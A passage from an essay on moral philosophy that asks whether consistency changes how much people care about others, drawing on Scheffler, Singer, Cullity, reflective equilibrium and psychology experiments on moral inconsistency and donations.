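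Williams was attacking impartial moral theories, not trying to show that partiality is universalizable. He thought that a person without deep attachments to particular people would not have enough reason to go on living, let alone to care about being impartial. He held that some loyalties, including loyalty to our own species, need no further argument.

Someone who values consistency can accept much of this. The husband can dive in without thinking of a rule, as long as he would agree afterwards that another man would also be allowed to save his own wife, and it would be strange if he didn't. The example also shows little about how much extra weight he may give her, because the two people are in equal danger and he has to choose one. It doesn't show that he could leave five strangers to drown for her sake, or let a stranger die to spare her a cold.

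### Scheffler's multiplier

The size of the extra weight is easier to discuss with a number attached. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, was responding to the theory that everyone must always bring about the best available outcome, judged impartially. This theory lets people attend to their own projects only in strict proportion to the value of doing so from an impersonal point of view. He proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits each person to give her own interests up to M times as much weight as anyone else's. Suppose she would prefer to do P. She may do it unless there is some alternative, A, that meets two conditions:

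1. A would have a better outcome overall, with everyone's interests counted equally.
2. The total loss to others if she does P instead of A is more than M times what she would lose by doing A instead of P.

The prerogative always leaves the agent free to do what is best overall. Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, reads it as covering anything the agent naturally wants, including another person's well-being, so a mother can use it to favour her daughter.

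Suppose a woman would lose 5 units of her own good by helping a stranger. With M at 10, she has to help only if the stranger would otherwise lose more than 50 units. With M at 1,000, the stranger's loss has to be more than 5,000.

| What the stranger would lose | M = 1 | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units (a missed train) | Must help | May refuse | May refuse |
| 500 units (a broken leg) | Must help | Must help | May refuse |
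| 10,000 units (death) | Must help | Must help | Must help |

In a simple choice like this, where the stranger has a relative weight of 1, M sets a minimum for λ, the overall weight of other people's good against the agent's own aims. That minimum is 0.1 when M is 10 and 0.001 when M is 1,000.

The rule "Everyone may count their own interests ten times over" refers to no particular individual, and neither does the same rule with a thousand in place of ten. A woman who adopts the second rule has to accept that strangers may leave her with a broken leg to save themselves a little trouble. If she accepts that, she is as consistent as somebody who adopts the first. She is impartial if the multiplier, M, is 1 and close to Sidgwick's egoist if it is large enough, and consistency doesn't determine which value she should choose.

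Scheffler left the size of M open and called the mathematical precision "wholly artificial". In practice, we would have to set M by looking at cases. With these figures, an M of 2,000 or more would allow the woman to let a stranger die to avoid losing 5 units. Most people would reject an M that high because of this case, and their objection would be a moral judgment rather than a point of logic.

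He also wrote that "coherence is not enough", since a coherent life can be a bad one. He considered letting people do whatever they liked for half their time, provided that they did what was best in the other half. This would split each person into a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist, who always does what is best overall. It would also protect any project, including that of a sadist who earns his living by torturing political prisoners and whose values might fit his actions perfectly.

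Kagan used a consistency argument against the prerogative itself. Most of us think we don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But any M high enough to let us keep the money would seem to let us kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since in both cases somebody dies and we end up $10,000 better off than we otherwise would. Scheffler replied that preventing deaths usually requires a far greater sacrifice than not causing them. Feeding starving people in distant countries would take up a large part of someone's life, but she gives up nothing by not mailing them poisoned food. This reply is weaker when the sacrifices are equal, as they are in Kagan's example, and Scheffler also explored a ban on harming people for the sake of one's own less-than-best ends. Under such a ban, killing would count as different from letting die, so M would no longer settle every case.

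### Race, nation and family

Common sense supports partiality to family and country. Singer (2004) notes in *Outsiders* that thinkers from many times and places also found it obvious that we have special obligations to people of our own religion, race or ethnic group, though most contemporary ethicists and political theorists do not. He argues that if the strength of those earlier intuitions was not a good enough reason to accept them, then the strength of our intuitions about fellow citizens isn't either, and we need some other test.

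This consistency argument is about evidence. It shows that feeling sure we may favour fellow citizens is not enough to justify doing so, but it doesn't show that favouring them is wrong. Universalizability can't be the other test, because the rule "everyone may favour members of their own race" names no individual and so passes as easily as the mother's rule. Anyone who defends favouring family only on the ground that her rule is universal also defends racial favouritism.

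She needs to say why being someone's child matters. The Uehiro Centre's *Fellow-Citizens, Foreigners, and Statistical Lives* approaches this question by imagining people who care much more about anyone born on a Tuesday. Their preference seems dubious even though it is sincere. Parents usually have deep personal relationships with their children, which could justify giving the children more weight. We have no such relationship with most of our fellow citizens, so the post concludes that sharing a nationality may well be as irrelevant as being born on a Tuesday.

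If that is right, Singer's analogy applies much more easily to favouring one's nation than to favouring one's family. People of the same race or nation can be complete strangers, but a mother and the daughter she has raised cannot. The analogy may still apply to some kinds of family favouritism. A man who favours a cousin he has never met, purely because they share grandparents, also has no personal relationship to cite as a reason.

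There are arguments for favouring one's own nation. In a comment under the post, one reader cites the political philosopher David Miller, who argues that nations share the features that justify partiality among relatives and friends. Another suggests that favouring fellow citizens produces roughly just results, because nearly everyone is somebody's fellow citizen. The post's author replies that nations have vastly different resources. A rule that everyone should look after their own is universal, but it helps a child in a rich country much more than one in a poor country.

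### Partiality for the sake of results

An impartialist can allow a good deal of partiality without agreeing that it matters in itself. Sidgwick, whom Scheffler quotes, thought that each person is better able to provide for his own happiness than for other people's, because he knows his own needs and has more chances to meet them. He added that self-interest motivates most people more easily than anything else, so the world might be less happy if everyone tried to care about others as much as themselves. On this account, a father should cook for his own children because he knows what they will eat and is home at dinner time, and this arrangement does the most good even if his children count no more than any others.

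Broad thought that a neutralist who argued this way would also have to explain why common sense treats special obligations as basic when, on this view, they are only useful. He suggested, and repeated in a passage collected in Broad (1971), *Self and others*, that a society whose members would make sacrifices for it would tend to defeat both a society of egoists and one whose members were just as ready to make sacrifices for rival societies. After a long period of conflict, the survivors would be societies whose members admired self-sacrifice within the group and disapproved of extending it further. People would then find limited altruism obvious whether or not it was correct. Broad concluded only that the common-sense rejection of neutralism does not disprove it, which is more cautious than the later attempt to debunk egoism.

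Scheffler stressed how different this kind of partiality is from his prerogative. A person who favours her family for the sake of results still aims at the best outcome overall, so her λ is still 1. How much favouritism she can justify depends on facts that can change. John Stuart Mill wrote that people rarely have the chance to be public benefactors, except for one in a thousand, and that the rest can attend to the interests of a few. But Singer (1997), in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, observes that anyone with a credit card can now phone in a donation and have aid workers distributing food within days. Cooking for one's own children can still be justified after this change, but the bicycle is harder to justify.

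The impartialist might still say that parents who could never buy their children presents would soon give up on helping anyone. The Uehiro Centre's post accepts that trying to be completely impartial would probably be self-defeating, but adds that, on a utilitarian view, people now almost certainly give far too much priority to their own.

### The second drowning child

Singer's essay begins with a question he asks his students. If they saw a child drowning in a shallow pond on the way to a lecture, would they have to help? They could easily wade in and pull the child out, but they would get their clothes muddy and miss their first class. The students agree unanimously that they would have to do it, even if other people were walking past without helping. Virtually all also agree that it would make no difference if the child were in another country, provided they could save the child without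 danger or great sacrifice. Singer then tells them that they are already in this position, since the price of a shirt or a night out can save a life abroad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* describes this as a move from a particular obligation to rescue the child in front of me now to a general obligation to rescue every dying child I can, anywhere. This move is the hardest case for the view that consistency settles only who counts. A student who has given up a clean pair of trousers to save a stranger's child has to explain what has changed if she refuses to do it again the next morning.

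A person who gives her own interests extra weight still faces this difficulty. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, points out that it arises for anyone who thinks we must help when helping requires a trivial sacrifice from us and not helping would be catastrophic for somebody else. A person can accept that requirement and still give her own interests far more weight than other people's. But a great many people are in desperate need, and if she applies the requirement to each of them in turn, her total sacrifice will be extreme.

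In his 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Cullity examined two ways of counting what a person gives. Brand-Ballard explains the difference in a review with the same title. An iterative approach treats each threatened life as if it were the first, while an aggregative approach takes account of how much the giver has already given.

Suppose 300 children need rescuing, one after another. Each child would lose 10,000 units by drowning, and the student would lose 5 units by each rescue. On the iterative approach, she compares 5 units with 10,000 every time. On a simple aggregative approach, she adds her loss from the next rescue to everything she has given up so far, multiplies the total by M, and compares the result with the 10,000 units the next child would lose.

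| | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each rescue counted separately | 300 rescues, costing 1,500 units | 300 rescues, costing 1,500 units |
| Past sacrifices counted with the next one | 199 rescues, costing 995 units | 1 rescue, costing 5 units |

In the top row, she has to carry out every rescue as long as each one takes little from her, whether she counts herself ten times or a thousand times. In real life, each gift would hurt more as she became poorer. Someone with an M of 1,000 could stop when she would lose 10 units from the next rescue alone, but someone with an M of 10 would have to continue until she would lose 1,000.

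Adding up the costs and benefits on both sides wouldn't help her either. Even with M at 1,000, her total loss of 1,500 units counts as 1,500,000, which is less than the 3,000,000 the children would lose between them. The aggregative approach limits what she has to do because it compares her whole history of giving with the needs of one child. The student has to explain why that is the right comparison.

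Cullity at first found it hard to see how she could. The reason to help the next child is that the child needs help, and earlier rescues don't reduce that need. If she thinks of the children as a group to which she has already given enough, she overlooks that each is a separate person. He also rejected Liam Murphy's view that she need do only what would be her fair share if everyone helped. When others refuse, those who remain can form a new group and divide the rest of the work, which makes the demand on each of them large again. Singer's students had said something similar about the people walking past the pond.

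The student's λ has not changed. Consistency has only made her apply the same exchange rate every time, but helping that often could take over her life. Consistency can therefore increase the total help she owes without changing the rate, so the claim that it never strengthens concern is only partly right, at least for a person who used to help once and then stop. She could avoid the larger total by levelling down and deciding that she never had to save the first child, but almost nobody is willing to say that.

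She could also adopt the rule that nobody has to give more than a certain amount over a lifetime. The rule names no individual, so universalizability doesn't exclude it, and it treats past giving as a relevant difference between the first child and the two-hundredth. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes amending Scheffler's prerogative instead, so that costs, values and reasons no longer stand in a fixed proportion. But either way, she still has to answer Cullity's point that the two-hundredth child is in as much danger as the first.

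Cullity finds the same problem beyond compassion, in the principle that we should accept small limits on our own freedom to prevent large limits on other people's. This sounds reasonable when it stops somebody from making a deafening noise all night. But people who are very sensitive to exhaust fumes would be much freer if others gave up polluting cars, and people who hate crowds would be freer if others kept off the streets. Each restriction is slight, but together they would leave us with far less liberty than most of us could tolerate.

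Cullity eventually rejected the iterative approach with an argument that turns its conclusion against its starting point:

1. We have to save a drowning man partly because of what he would lose, including his friendships, his projects and his place in a community.
2. If it would be wrong for someone to have a thing, his interest in having it can't be what requires us to help him get it. When a gangster's gun jams, nobody has to help him fix it.
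3. If the iterative approach is correct, it is wrong to pursue friendships and projects beyond what a life focused on helping others allows.
4. The drowning man's interest in such a life would then give us no reason to save him, which contradicts the judgment about rescue that the whole argument began with.

Cullity concluded that we may pursue any good important enough that other people have a duty to help us keep it. If he is right, people who demand unlimited giving are being inconsistent.

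Brand-Ballard doubts that the gangster example supports the second step. A gangster's aims are wrong in themselves, but friendship is not, even if it sometimes takes time that could have been spent saving a life. He imagines a man who drops a bag of diamonds in a river, most of them stolen but some his own. We may have a stronger reason to leave the bag where it is, but the man's interest in his own diamonds still gives us some reason to retrieve it. The drowning man's friendships could likewise give us a reason to save him, even if he ought to have spent less time on them. Nothing outweighs that reason, because letting him drown would not make anybody more generous.

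Even if Cullity's argument succeeds, the student can't go back to helping once and then stopping. In *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of the same book, he still accepts some demands based on the aggregative approach, and holds that the comparison with saving a life rules out some kinds of personal spending. She may keep her friends and the projects that shape her life, but she would need a better defence than partiality for many of her smaller purchases.

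## What reflective equilibrium does to a weak sentiment

A student who hears Singer's argument about the pond may be certain that she must save the child and fairly sure that it is fine to buy a new shirt. If she finds no relevant difference between the cases, she has to give something up, and many philosophers would use reflective equilibrium to decide what. A strong conviction is likely to survive the process, but it is less clear what happens to a weak sentiment, such as a faint concern for pigs in someone who likes bacon.

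### Rawls's procedure

John Rawls set out the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person using it does roughly the following:

1. She collects her considered judgments, which are the ones she makes when she is well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. They can be about particular cases or about general principles.
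2. She sets aside any that she makes hesitantly.
3. She looks for principles that fit the remaining judgments, explain them and extend them to new cases.
4. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other.
5. She repeats this until they agree. Rawls treated even convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance as only "provisional fixed points", which she could still revise later.

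The second step might remove a weak sentiment before the dog lover has compared it with anything. But a sentiment can be weak in two ways. She might be unsure whether pigs matter at all, or she might be quite sure that they matter a little. Rawls's rule excludes only the sentiment she is unsure about.

The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence in a judgment is no reason to dismiss it at the start, even though it makes the judgment likely to be rejected later. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality and liberty, though he has little confidence in either. If he discards those hesitant judgments, he will build his principles only from his prejudices. The dog lover would do something similar if she ignored the unease she felt when driving behind a lorry full of pigs.

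Norman Daniels, who did the most to develop the method after Rawls, distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow kind, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and makes only minor corrections. This can still help a weak sentiment because, as *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* points out, the principles extend her judgments into areas where she had no confidence at first. For example, a principle she adopted because of her judgments about dogs may also cover pigs.

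In wide reflective equilibrium, the dog lover also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters such as psychology, biology and what a person is. Daniels required these theories to have some independent support. Suppose she believes pigs hardly feel pain, but only because she is sure eating them is acceptable. That belief then adds nothing to the case for eating them.

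### Three beliefs about pork

Suppose a woman holds three beliefs with different degrees of confidence:

- Causing severe pain for minor pleasure is wrong (95%).
- Farming pigs causes severe pain for minor pleasure (80%).
- Eating pork is permissible (60%).

If it is wrong to buy what people produce by wrongful cruelty, these beliefs can't all be true. At most two of them are, so her three confidences should add up to no more than 200%. They add up to 235%, which means that she has to lose at least 35 percentage points somewhere. She has three main ways to do it:

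- **Give up the practice.** She decides that eating pork is wrong.
- **Weaken the principle.** She decides that it is wrong to cause severe pain for minor pleasure only when the victim is a human or a pet.
- **Find a relevant difference.** She decides that pig farming is unlike the things her principle forbids, perhaps because pigs suffer less than she thought or because pork is more than a minor pleasure.

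Her initial confidence in each belief can determine which of these she chooses. If each belief rests on separate grounds, the probability she gave to all three being true was 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 0.456. Once she sees that they can't all be true, she rules out that possibility and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Her confidence that eating pork is permissible falls from 60% to (0.60 − 0.456) ÷ (1 − 0.456), or about 26%. The table applies the same calculation to two other people.

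| What the person mainly does | Severe pain for minor pleasure is wrong | Pig farming causes it | Eating pork is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up pork | 95% → 91% | 80% → 63% | 60% → 26% |
| Weakens the principle | 60% → 22% | 90% → 81% | 90% → 81% |
| Finds a difference | 95% → 90% | 60% → 18% | 90% → 79% |

Each person mostly gives up the belief she was least sure of, and all three end up consistent. Even the woman who stops eating pork becomes less confident that farming causes severe pain, although she has learned nothing new about pigs. If she wanted a wide equilibrium, she would find out how farmers keep pigs.

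Rawls's first step may also rule out a pork eater's judgment that eating pork is permissible, since she stands to lose something if it is wrong. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, cite studies suggesting that people who want to go on eating meat find reasons to believe that animals don't suffer on factory farms. They add that people can interpret a principle loosely to excuse what they want to do. This is a reason to distrust the second and third people in the table if they enjoy pork. But we could hardly disqualify everyone with a stake in the answer, since a lifelong vegetarian would also prefer not to have been wrong.

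The percentages measure how sure these people are, not how much they care. A woman could be 99% confident that pigs matter and still think they matter very little. But the first belief is partly about weight, so if she keeps it and applies it to pigs, it sets a minimum for how much their pain counts, as the verdict on Fred did.

Reflective equilibrium can therefore change intensity as well as domain, because people's considered judgments include judgments about how much others count. It can also lower intensity. The person who weakens the principle may end up with less concern for pigs than she started with, and she has followed the method as faithfully as the woman who gave up pork.

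### Marius's question

Rawls described a person fitting judgments to principles, but people often compare two cases without mentioning a principle. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning and illustrate it with a story from Norway under Nazi occupation.

Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed snow-blind and close to death at a family's door. The family began to nurse him. The mother admired him, but she knew the Nazis would murder them all if they found him, and she reluctantly said the family would have to hand him over. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in danger. The thought of that family surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could see no relevant difference between him and Jan. The family decided to do all they could to save Jan.

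The mother already felt compassion for Jan before Marius spoke. Marius's question made Jan count for more against her family's safety, so the comparison strengthened her concern without extending it to anyone new. But Campbell admits that the mother could have answered that, despite her love for Marius, the family in Oslo would have to give him up too. That answer would have been just as consistent, and it would have meant giving Jan up to the Nazis.

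Applied to dogs and pigs, the model has five steps:

1. The woman has a quick response to each case. Cruelty to dogs horrifies her, and pig farming doesn't.
2. She notices that the cases are similar and looks for a difference, such as that dogs are intelligent.
3. She checks whether this difference seems to matter and whether it is real. In Kumar and May's version, a trusted friend tells her a story about how intelligent pigs are. If no difference holds up, she feels uncomfortable about the inconsistency and wants to remove it.
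4. She revises whichever response she finds less tenable, or suggests another difference.
5. If she suggests another difference, she tests it on new cases and repeats the process.

On one view, comparing cases is a good way to handle clashes between our fast, emotional responses and our slower, deliberate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes this view as one of the more optimistic reactions to evidence that people reason badly about morality.

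The responses in this model can be feelings and motivations as well as beliefs. Two responses are inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions in a single case. Campbell and Kumar can therefore say that a person's horror about dogs and her indifference to pigs are inconsistent with each other, even if Hume was right that feelings can lag behind judgments without contradiction. Changing only her opinion about pigs would not resolve that inconsistency.

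The philosopher Norbert Paulo complains that most people who reason from cases don't explain how they resolve inconsistencies. He thinks Campbell and Kumar do better, but that their model still leaves too much out. A person can use it to decide which response to reject, but it doesn't produce a rule for the next case. It also helps little when the problem isn't a conflict between two responses to similar cases.

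Paulo's example is a student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre for advice in occupied Paris. The student could stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French forces. He couldn't do both, but feeling drawn to both was not inconsistent, because caring for one's mother and fighting the Nazis are not similar cases. He already knew that his mother and his country both counted, but he needed to know how much, and comparing similar cases gave him no way to find out.

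Paulo proposes that people draw a tentative rule from each case they settle, as judges do with precedents. Marius's mother might conclude that a family may put itself at risk to help someone in danger if there is a considerable chance of success. If a later case seems different, she can narrow the rule by adding a condition, as long as the narrower rule still supports her decision about Jan. This would stop her from forgetting him once the fear returned. It also lets her use her past decisions when she faces a single hard case. But she had to decide how much Jan counted before she could write the rule.

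Campbell and Kumar's fourth step depends on what makes a response "less tenable". In the mother's case, her love for Marius probably settled the matter. A woman who cared only mildly about dogs might give up that feeling instead of changing what she eats for breakfast.

### A small network

In the models so far, a person notices a conflict and then decides what to revise. Some psychologists think the attitudes involved change together. Holyoak and Powell (2019), in *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction*, argue that emotion interacts with beliefs, values and moral principles through coherence-based reasoning, which operates at least partly below conscious awareness.

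Constraint satisfaction means finding the combination of attitudes that best fits the links between them. Some links are supportive, so holding one attitude makes the other easier to hold, while others are conflicting, so one attitude weakens the other. Influence runs both ways along a link, so reaching a conclusion can strengthen the beliefs that led to it. Psychologists call this a coherence shift.

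Reflective equilibrium is the main challenge to the claim that coherence does not change intensity, because it changes the strengths of the attitudes. In an invented network of three attitudes, a woman's concern for dogs has a strength of 6, her concern for pigs 1, and her attachment to bacon 4. She sees no relevant difference between dogs and pigs, so those two concerns support each other. Her concern for pigs conflicts with her attachment to bacon.

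Let each attitude's new strength be its starting strength, plus half the current strength of every attitude that supports it, minus half the current strength of every attitude that conflicts with it. The starting strength stays in the sum because it stands for influences outside the network, such as her upbringing. In the first round:

- pigs: 1 + 3 − 2 = 2
- dogs: 6 + 0.5 = 6.5
- bacon: 4 − 0.5 = 3.5

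In the second round, the same rule gives pigs 2.5, dogs 7 and bacon 3. The numbers eventually settle at 4 for pigs, 8 for dogs and 2 for bacon. The table shows this result and three variations. A negative number means she has come to dismiss the concern.

| Network | Dogs | Pigs | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 → 8 | 1 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| She is much more attached to bacon | 6 → 5 | 1 → −2 | 10 → 11 |
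| As described, but she finds a relevant difference, which removes the link between dogs and pigs | 6 → 6 | 1 → −1.3 | 4 → 4.7 |
| She is much more attached to bacon, but a principle against causing severe pain for minor pleasure (6 → 10) also supports her concern for pigs | 6 → 10 | 1 → 8 | 10 → 6 |

In the first row, her concern for pigs rises from a sixth of her concern for dogs to half of it. Her concern for dogs also grows relative to her attachment to bacon, although nobody had suggested that she cared too little about dogs. If minds work like this, comparing two animals can raise the overall weight of her compassion as well as change the relative weight she gives each animal.

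In the second row, her attitudes all move in the opposite direction. Her attachment to bacon weakens her concern for pigs, which then no longer supports her concern for dogs. As a result, she levels down without deciding to, and ends up fonder of bacon than before and less concerned about dogs.

When the three attitudes are linked as in the first two rows, the final strength of her concern for pigs is twice its starting strength, plus the starting strength of her concern for dogs, minus that of her attachment to bacon. In the first row this is 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. Her concern for pigs starts so low that the two stronger attitudes largely determine where it finishes. Strong commitments raise the weak ones they support and lower those they conflict with, so the network doesn't favour weak sentiments as such.

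A weak sentiment also does better if it has several sources of support, as the last row shows. Adding one principle is enough to make up for her great love of bacon. But in a more realistic network, bacon would have support too, such as from Sunday breakfasts with her father and her wish not to be a difficult guest.

The figures are illustrative. Links weaker than one half would make all the changes in her concern for pigs smaller but wouldn't alter their direction. The network also uses a single number for each attitude, so it can't distinguish a woman who becomes more certain that pigs matter from one who starts to care more about them. Holyoak and Powell include emotions in the process, which suggests that both can happen. Hume would have expected the link between judgment and feeling to be weak, and experiments could test whether he was right.

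Someone who thinks consistency settles only who counts can reply that all this is psychology. A woman whose concern for dogs stays at 6 while her attachment to bacon stays at 4 hasn't contradicted herself, so consistency didn't require either to change. That is correct if consistency means only the absence of contradiction, but psychologists use "coherence" to mean how well attitudes support each other. If people seek that kind of coherence, their concern may become stronger or weaker even when logic would have allowed it to stay the same.

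### Singer's complaint

If strong commitments usually win, reflective equilibrium may do little more than make people's existing beliefs consistent. Singer made this complaint in the 1970s. He thought many of our moral judgments might come from religions we no longer accept, from warped views about sex, or from customs that helped groups survive in conditions that disappeared long ago. He saw no reason to test a moral theory by how well it fits judgments with such origins. A slave owner who matched his principles to his considered judgments might well reach a consistent defence of slavery.

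This matters for pigs because most people start out convinced that eating them is fine. In a narrow equilibrium, they would probably keep that conviction and find principles to suit it. Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, treats the charge of conservatism as long-standing, and Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, mentions a suggestion that philosophers moved from narrow to wide equilibrium to avoid it.

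In wide equilibrium, a person can revise any of her initial judgments. Michael DePaul argued that this could include something like a conversion, in which the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche convinces her to abandon much of what she believed. Catherine Elgin gave initial judgments slightly more protection. She thought we need a reason to give them up, but that considerations with no initial support can sometimes displace them. On either view, the slave owner has to consider the arguments against slavery and what he can learn about the people he owns.

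Brand-Ballard (2003) suggests that if common morality is itself inconsistent, people who apply reflective equilibrium properly may have to be more open to revising that morality than they usually admit. For example, the woman with three beliefs about pork can't keep all of them at full strength, however attached she is to the way things are.

But openness to revision doesn't guarantee that a weak sentiment will grow. Nietzsche scorned compassion, and someone he persuaded might care less about pigs than before. Singer's suspicion of inherited judgments can also weaken concern. Someone who concludes that her special feeling for dogs has no better origin than her indifference to pigs could stop trusting both.

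Singer later said that he had no objection to a wide equilibrium if it was wide enough to let people reject all of their ordinary moral beliefs, but that it would then no longer be a distinctive method. It does keep one distinctive feature, because a principle or theory has no influence unless the person herself accepts it. A woman could read every argument about pigs, check the facts about farming, and still think their pain matters only slightly. If her other beliefs fit with that, she has reached reflective equilibrium, and her concern for pigs is as weak as when she began.

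## How people resolve moral inconsistencies in experiments

Philosophers can list the ways the dog lover could become consistent, but finding out which ones people choose takes observation. A study that bears on the strength of concern has to record whether two judgments end up matching, which judgment changed, and preferably what people then did with their money or bought for lunch. Most experiments record only some of this.

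### How often people become consistent

People often judge equivalent cases differently, and often correct themselves when they get a second look. The 2026 conference paper *Fallible but improvable* reports two exploratory studies, with 148 and 451 participants, and a main online experiment with 1,313. In the main experiment, everyone judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They then judged the same cases again in one of three ways:

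1. They saw the cases in sequence on separate screens.
2. They saw both cases of a pair on one screen.
3. They saw both on one screen, after looking at their own first answers and saying whether those answers were consistent.

Across the three groups, 62% of the pairs were inconsistent in the first round. In the second round, participants resolved 46% of these inconsistencies and narrowed another 17%. They left 30% unchanged and made 7% worse.

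| | Separate screens | One screen | One screen, with the question about consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs fully resolved | 38% | 52% | 51% |
| Inconsistent pairs left unchanged | 37% | 25% | 29% |
| Average reduction in inconsistency score | 23% | 38% | 48% |

Showing the cases together clearly reduced inconsistency. The extra question may have reduced it a little more, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .069). Some people made their answers more consistent without acknowledging a problem, while others acknowledged one but didn't change their answers, much as Mary does with animals.

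The figure of 62% overstates how confused people were. A pair counted as fully consistent only if the two answers were identical, so someone who answered 5 to one case and 4 to the other did not qualify. The average first-round score across the five pairs was about 5 out of a possible 25, or a gap of about 1.7 points per inconsistent pair. Careless clicking may account for some of that, but it would not explain the improvement on its own. The scores also cover the pairs that began consistent, and random slips would have made some of those inconsistent while correcting other pairs.

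The scores are absolute differences between two answers, so they don't show whether people cared more or less afterwards. Suppose a woman rates the wrongness of hurting a dog at 6 and of hurting a pig at 2. Her score would fall from 4 to 0 whether she changed her answers to 6 and 6, 2 and 2, or 4 and 4. The experiment is still good evidence that people try to treat like cases alike.

### One dilemma, two switches

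Another experiment shows more about the direction in which people resolve inconsistencies. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) used two versions of the trolley problem, an imaginary case in which killing one person would save several. In the Divert version, flipping a switch sends a boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one worker instead of three. In the Drop version, flipping a switch opens a trapdoor under a large man, whose body stops the boxcar before it hits five others.

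The researchers recruited 300 participants online and showed each of them either one version or a combination of the two. In the combined version, both emergencies happened at once and there was time to flip only one switch.

| What participants saw | Divert | Drop | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert version alone | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Drop version alone | – | 41% | 59% |
| Both, with time for one switch | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

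People who see the cases separately seem to follow the principle that we may cause a death as a side effect of saving more people but may not use someone's death as the means. When people saw the two cases side by side, few chose the option that fits this principle. Most chose either to save the most lives or to harm nobody, and each rule gives the same answer in both cases. Barak-Corren and colleagues think people look for a principle they can easily put into words. They cite earlier work in which only a small minority could clearly explain the difference between such cases.

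If that is right, comparing cases can create disagreement. Of two people who would both have diverted the boxcar, one may resolve the conflict by accepting the trapdoor and the other by refusing to touch either switch. They would then disagree about how much the number of lives matters against a ban on killing, though both would still think, as they did from the start, that every worker counts.

The percentages can't quite establish this, because different people saw the different versions. Nobody was observed changing her mind, and a person who chose to drop the man might also have diverted the boxcar if there had been time. Inaction also rose only in comparison with the Divert version, where it was 24.5%, and was lower than the 59% in the Drop version. In later experiments, participants who had to choose between the two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though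 they found it more aversive.

Seeing cases together can also change which seems worse. *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies with 719 participants. People who judged the actions separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. People who judged them together thought the opposite. The numbers of people saved are easier to compare side by side, so joint presentation may give them more influence. Asking someone about dogs and pigs together may similarly draw attention to what the animals share and away from what a particular dog means to its owner.

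### Rokia and the millions

Charitable donations allow a more direct test of levelling up and levelling down, because we can measure them in dollars. People sometimes give far more to help one identified person than to help a large number they know only from statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) wanted to find out what would happen if they told people about this gap. In *Sympathy and callousness*, they observed that nobody can say what the right donation is, so the gap shows only that people care inconsistently, not that they give too much to identified victims or too little to statistical ones.

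In their first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania each earned five one-dollar bills for answering an unrelated survey. They then read a letter asking for donations to the charity Save the Children. Half saw a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali threatened with starvation. The others read statistics, for example that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. Before reading the letter, half of each group had a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

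| Average donation, out of $5 | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| After the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 |

The lesson almost eliminated the gap, and nearly all the change came from people giving less to Rokia. The overall average fell by about a third, from $2.00 to $1.31. This was almost pure levelling down, because people still cared about both kinds of victim and came to weight them nearly equally, but gave less in total.

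Participants who had the lesson behaved differently but did not report feeling any less sympathetic or upset, which seems to be the reverse of what Hume would have predicted. Among people who saw Rokia without a lesson, those with stronger feelings tended to give more (a correlation of 0.55). The correlation was weaker in the other three groups, between 0.33 and 0.39. The lesson may therefore have persuaded people to rely less on their sympathy, but with only about 30 people in each group, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance.

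The phrase "react more strongly" could have sounded like a criticism of giving too much, so the second study, with 99 people, described the gap to half of them as a weaker reaction to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and all four groups gave between $1.00 and $1.43 on average. This somewhat eases the concern about wording, although a study this small could have missed a modest effect.

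The third study dropped the lesson and put the statistics next to Rokia's picture. Among 159 people, the average gift to Rokia fell from $2.38 to $1.43, not much more than the $1.14 people gave after reading the statistics alone. In the fourth study, 165 people answered either arithmetic questions or questions about their feelings before reading the appeal. The arithmetic group gave less to Rokia than the feelings group, but neither exercise changed what people gave in response to statistics.

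Small and colleagues suggested that thinking could also increase generosity towards needy people for whom we feel little immediate sympathy, such as foreigners. They cited an experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues in which participants decided who deserved subsidized AIDS drugs. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for catching the disease. Without the distraction, liberals gave blamed patients as much help as blameless ones, while conservatives still favoured the blameless. This fits the network model of coherence, in which the result depends on the other commitments a person brings to the comparison.

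The donation studies would be strong evidence against the idea that consistency can only widen concern, but their results are not secure. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) repeated the first study, which included the lesson, and the third, which showed statistics next to Rokia's picture, but asked about hypothetical donations. They found no sign that people would give more to an identified victim. The type of victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, with an upper limit of about 0.3%. A database of replications lists this as a failed replication of Small and colleagues.

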